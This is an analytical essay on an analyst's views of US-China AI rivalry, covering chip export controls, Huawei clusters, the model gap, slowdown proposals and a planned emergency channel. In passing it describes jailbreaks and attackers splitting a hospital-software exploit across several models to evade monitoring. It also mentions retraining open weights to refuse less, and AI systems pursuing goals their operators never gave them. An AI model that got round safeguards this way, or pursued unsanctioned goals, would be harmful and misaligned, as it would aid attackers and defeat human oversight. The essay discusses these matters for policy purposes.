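Chan told Congress that domestic companies supplied nearly 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, and that Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more of the market. The shift doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese companies can supply chips in large numbers. They can gain share simply because Nvidia isn't allowed to sell its best chips in China and Beijing has been reluctant to approve the H200.

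It is also hard to say how much of China's effort the controls caused. Chan notes in his testimony that China founded its two largest chip manufacturers, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000, and that in 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. He thinks American restrictions under Trump and then Biden made these ambitions an urgent priority. That is plausible, but China would have built some of these factories anyway. Edelman asked on the podcast whether the US had created a "self-fulfilling prophecy", and admitted that we may never know.

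### Making do with weaker chips

Chan doubts that Huawei will ever match Nvidia chip for chip. The semiconductor industry moves so fast, he said, that China is like "a Chinese fast train trying to catch a bullet train". He expects China to make progress in other ways.

One approach is to connect many weaker chips into a large cluster. Huawei sells such clusters, including the CloudMatrix 384 and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, and can draw on what it learned about networking from building 5G systems. These clusters use more electricity than American equipment for the same work, but China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries because it added over 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025.

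Another is multi-patterning. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print very fine lines in a single pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it can't sell them to China. Chinese manufacturers instead use older machines and print the pattern in several passes, each adding some of the lines. Every pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, so more chips come out faulty and each working chip costs more.

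Chan also mentioned hybrid bonding, which joins pieces of silicon directly so they work more like one chip. SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

He is most optimistic about inference, which means running a trained model. AI agents need a lot of inference because they call a model repeatedly during long tasks. Chan thinks Chinese chips may be good enough for inference even if they stay well behind Nvidia's.

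### Whether compute decides the contest

McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, accepts that clusters can make up for weak chips, but he thinks China can't make enough chips to put in them. He told CFR in the spring of 2026 that, even on the most generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. He also said Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and, on Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times worse in two years.

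Chan's figure of 750,000 new Huawei chips in 2026 seems less impressive beside these numbers, because the chips differ so much in power. The two men largely agree about the hardware, but Chan expects export controls to slow Chinese AI without stopping it. McGuire expects them to hurt more each year, because each new generation of models needs more compute to train. He said that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, unless the US supplied a lot of it.

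K3 came out a few months after McGuire said this. It is evidence against the view that the controls had already put the frontier out of reach, but it doesn't refute McGuire, who was talking about a period that hasn't arrived yet.

Schneider goes further and argues that people should watch how much AI a country can run, not the gap between the best models. In the long run, he says, rival countries will have similar data and ideas because each can copy the other. By ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world has ten to thirteen times as much access to AI chips as China, and he expects that ratio to last the next five years. Serving a model to millions of users takes far more compute than training it, so a country can have an excellent model and still be unable to use it widely.

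Moonshot's overloaded service illustrates Schneider's point. But Chan said in Scientific American that publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own hardware, which he called "an amplifying effect". This helps a Chinese model spread abroad. It does much less for factories and hospitals in China, which would still depend mostly on chips Chinese companies can get. Schneider's ratio may therefore matter more than K3's test scores for Beijing's plan to put AI into the whole economy.

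Both sides' arguments also depend on compute that China doesn't make. In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China got two-fifths of its AI compute through cloud services. McGuire said in the spring that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud.

That makes Chan's verdict on export controls harder to test, because the controls he was judging had a large loophole. It also complicates a remark in his July explainer, where he said many people outside China had not thought that such large models "could be trained and developed on Chinese hardware". The size of a model doesn't show where its developer trained it. If Washington's November move to close the cloud loophole works, the next Chinese models will better show what the country can do with its own chips.

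### The gap at the end of 2026

On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Raschka reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, but this doesn't mean that China has caught up, because the strongest American models are closed.

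Chan's May estimate of three to nine months has held up better than the talk of a gap of only weeks. Schneider's estimate in July and Ahmed's warning in November both fall within that range. But the range is wide, and K3's fall from third to ninth in two months shows how quickly a Chinese lab can move from one end of it towards the other.

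## His views on AI risk, slowing down and talks with China

With China only months behind, any American slowdown seems to risk the US lead, but by the autumn of 2026 some of the most powerful people in the American AI industry were asking for one. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to create a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in capability, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). That month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed similar views.

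Politicians in Washington replied by citing competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the labs accountable for what they create but also said it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported both remarks for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

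Chan joined this debate a few days later on the Brookings podcast episode *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), with his colleague Elham Tabassi and the host, Thomas Wright. They discussed runaway AI, regulation, the rivalry with China, and whether existential fears were overshadowing more immediate threats. Chan had already taken positions on all these topics in the spring.

### Misuse before runaway AI

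In May, Chan called the risk from AGI "overblown", but he said people may have underestimated the danger of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He wanted the US to drop its all-out race mentality, keep the best models and add basic safeguards.

In House testimony a month earlier, Chan explained why he worries about misuse. He told the committee that Washington was right to pay attention to China's own AI capabilities but should not overlook terrorists, criminals and third countries. A sophisticated attacker might divide its work between American and Chinese models. For example, a criminal group could ask one model to explain how a hospital's software works, a second to look for flaws in it and a third to write the code that exploits them. Each company would see only a fragment, which might look like ordinary programming.

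Companies would find this hard to spot, because many legitimate customers also use both countries' models.

Chan also cited findings by the US government's AI testing centre and others that Chinese models were worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A well-guarded American model offers limited protection if an attacker can get the same help from a Chinese one. Chan therefore argued that the US has an interest in urging Chinese labs to improve their safety practices, even while it competes with them.

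Chan's position on regulation is quite different from Johnson's. He told Congress that policy on AI risks was "largely underdeveloped" and mostly left to private companies, which can't monitor misuse comprehensively on their own, let alone enforce rules against it.

However, his safety proposals fit awkwardly with his support for open models. In the same testimony, he suggested that Washington might pay American labs to develop more of them. A company that runs a model as a service can look for suspicious requests and block a customer. It can do neither once someone downloads the weights and runs the model privately, and that person can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. A capable attacker has good reason to choose an open model, so the monitoring Chan wants would work best on people who use closed ones.

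Some open-weight models may be worth this risk, since a weak model gives an attacker little help and can be very useful to everyone else. The case is harder to make for a model close to the frontier. Chan would need to specify the level of capability at which a developer should stop publishing its weights, and his spring proposals don't include one.

Chan's ranking is a reasonable guide to what governments should do first, because criminals and hostile groups already exist and need only a model good enough to help them. But if he is wrong about AGI, the basic safeguards he recommends would leave much of the danger from runaway AI in place. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons won't stop a system from pursuing goals its operators never gave it.

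He does discuss loss of control when he writes about armed forces. His fullest statement on this is in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview by Hass and Chan from just before Trump's trip to Beijing in May. Chan warned of an arms race in which both countries feel pressure to put AI into military operations as fast as possible, perhaps sacrificing safety precautions and human oversight. He thought Xi Jinping might want official talks to reduce the risk of miscalculation, unintended escalation or loss of control. In this scenario, governments create the danger by deploying a system too early, even if it is nowhere near AGI.

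### What a lead of a few months is worth

In their interview of 14 May, Douthat put to Chan the hawks' objection that if AGI is two to six years away, a lead of a few months over an authoritarian rival could matter a great deal.

The objection is stronger than it may sound, because a lead of a few months could matter more with AGI than in most industries. A carmaker that launches a better battery six months before a rival gains no permanent advantage, but AGI could do AI research. The country that built it first might use it to build a better system, then use that one to build another, while its rival was still working at human speed. A six-month lead could then grow until the rival could never catch up. The leader might also use its system to find weaknesses in the rival's computer networks or weapons.

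Chan replied that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that Beijing isn't aiming for it. The first point is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. If nobody knows, AGI might arrive in two years, and a government might reasonably prepare for that even if it thought a later date more likely. To dismiss the hawks' worry, Chan would have to show that short timelines are very unlikely, not just uncertain.

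His point about Beijing is stronger, since racing is less urgent if China is pursuing a different goal. But as he acknowledges, DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, and Beijing could change its mind if an American lab seemed close to success. Chinese models are only months behind, so it wouldn't have much catching up to do. The hawks are asking what China would do in the last year before AGI, and Chan describes only what it wants now.

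It also leaves open what the US should do if the signs begin to favour short timelines. Chan wants America to keep the best models and to give up the all-out race. These aims are compatible as long as safeguards cause little delay, but if proper testing took six months, he would have to choose between them.

A lead is useful partly because it gives a country time to be careful. The hawks, though, would lose that benefit by refusing ever to give up any of the lead for safety.

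Amodei's later proposal gives a rough idea of how much of the American lead a slowdown could use up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Chan's May estimate put Chinese models three to nine months behind. If the wait delayed American progress by its full length and China carried on as before, a single 90-day wait would use up all of a three-month lead, or a third of a nine-month one. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American researchers would continue with other work during the wait, and Chinese labs that learn from the outputs of American models would have fewer new models to copy. But labs would have to wait again with each big advance, and the delays would add up.

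Slowing down has far fewer downsides if China slows down too. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all the developers slow down but any company that pauses alone risks falling behind. Governments face the same dilemma, and much of the American debate assumes that China would keep going.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the idea that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS" and one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries.

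The evidence from China is more mixed. Matt Sheehan, a guest on Chan's podcast in May, and Sophie Zhuang studied the Chinese reaction to calls for an AI slowdown in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026). They found that Chinese officials had pushed back, while people in the technology and policy communities were sceptical but did not reject the calls outright. They compare this to the reaction in the United States. American negotiators therefore have people in those communities to talk to, but Beijing may still not agree to anything.

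The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes are more hostile. They argue that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate are trying to contain China, and Qi's article describes Amodei's letter as an effort to protect the American lead. The article appeared in a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers think. The suspicion has some basis, though, since Johnson and Bessent both justified their positions by the need to stay ahead.

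### "Let's just start talking"

Chan said in May that the US and Chinese governments should "just start talking." He thought it was too early for binding limits or inspections because they trusted each other so little.

In the interview with Hass, Chan proposed a modest agenda for the talks. The two countries would first agree on nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, including limits on the help models give with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Common standards would hinder what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for whichever country's model has the weakest rules. The governments would also exchange limited information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts people used and what they seemed to want. Finally, they would set up an emergency hotline, so that during an AI-enabled attack each side could quickly tell the other what it knew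 and avoid blaming the wrong country.

He made a similar argument to Congress in April, saying the two countries should consider common safety protocols and communication channels where their interests overlap. The May version expresses the same view in more detail.

Chan argues that none of this requires broad trust, because both countries are potential targets and neither would have to stop competing. The unofficial talks on AI and national security that Brookings has held with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019 offer some support for his view. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says mutual interest, not mutual trust, has kept them going through periods of high tension. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, which endorsed Chan's agenda, says the talks helped prepare the first official US-China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024.

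Scholars can keep talking without giving anything away, but Chan's proposal would require governments to share information that their rivals could use. American labs already exchange information about suspicious accounts to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. If they told Beijing which patterns of use they look for, they might help those companies avoid detection. An exchange would have to be limited to information that helps catch terrorists without revealing how the labs detect distillation.

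Low trust, his reason for putting off inspections, is also open to question. It makes inspections hard to negotiate, but it is also why countries want them. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in 1987, when they were still adversaries. AI is harder to inspect. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build them, but someone checking what a data centre is training might have to see commercial and military secrets. Chan's caution therefore makes more sense as a point about the technology than about trust.

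Chris McGuire is more hawkish than Chan on chips but more ambitious about talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as seeking agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The article objects that this would treat the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. Chan is closer to the article's position and told Hass that neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its military use of AI. Guidelines and a hotline don't slow either country's AI development, so McGuire's approach would do more to reduce the pressure to race if it worked.

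According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to the Geneva meeting to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift export controls, and the meeting failed to deliver meaningful progress. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the official dialogue on AI then stopped for two years.

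Chan expected Xi to use the May 2026 summit to seek a limit on American efforts to hold back Chinese AI. Carnegie argues that Washington should refuse any bargain that trades chips for safety commitments. If Chan is right and Washington takes Carnegie's advice, the two sides will again want to discuss different things, and their shared fear of terrorists may be one of the few subjects they both want to discuss.

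Trump and Xi did agree at the summit to set up an official AI dialogue, as the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements. By November the plans included an emergency channel for AI incidents. On 23 November Brookings held an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel.

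These plans closely resemble Chan's agenda, but he may not have influenced them. Treasury officials had said before the summit that Trump and Xi would discuss threats from nonstate actors, and other experts were recommending similar measures. Still, the agreement shows that he judged well what the two governments would accept.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that distrust is fundamental but argues that fragmented bureaucracies are a further obstacle to making the channel useful. It says each country needs agencies that can test models, decide what counts as dangerous and authorise a response. Without them, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". The US has the added problem that many senior officials leave when a new administration takes over.

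If a Chinese official calls a hotline to report that an AI system is attacking a power grid, the American who answers must know which lab to contact and have the authority to act on what the lab finds. Chan is right that the two governments can start talking before they trust each other, but they will need to settle these arrangements before an emergency.
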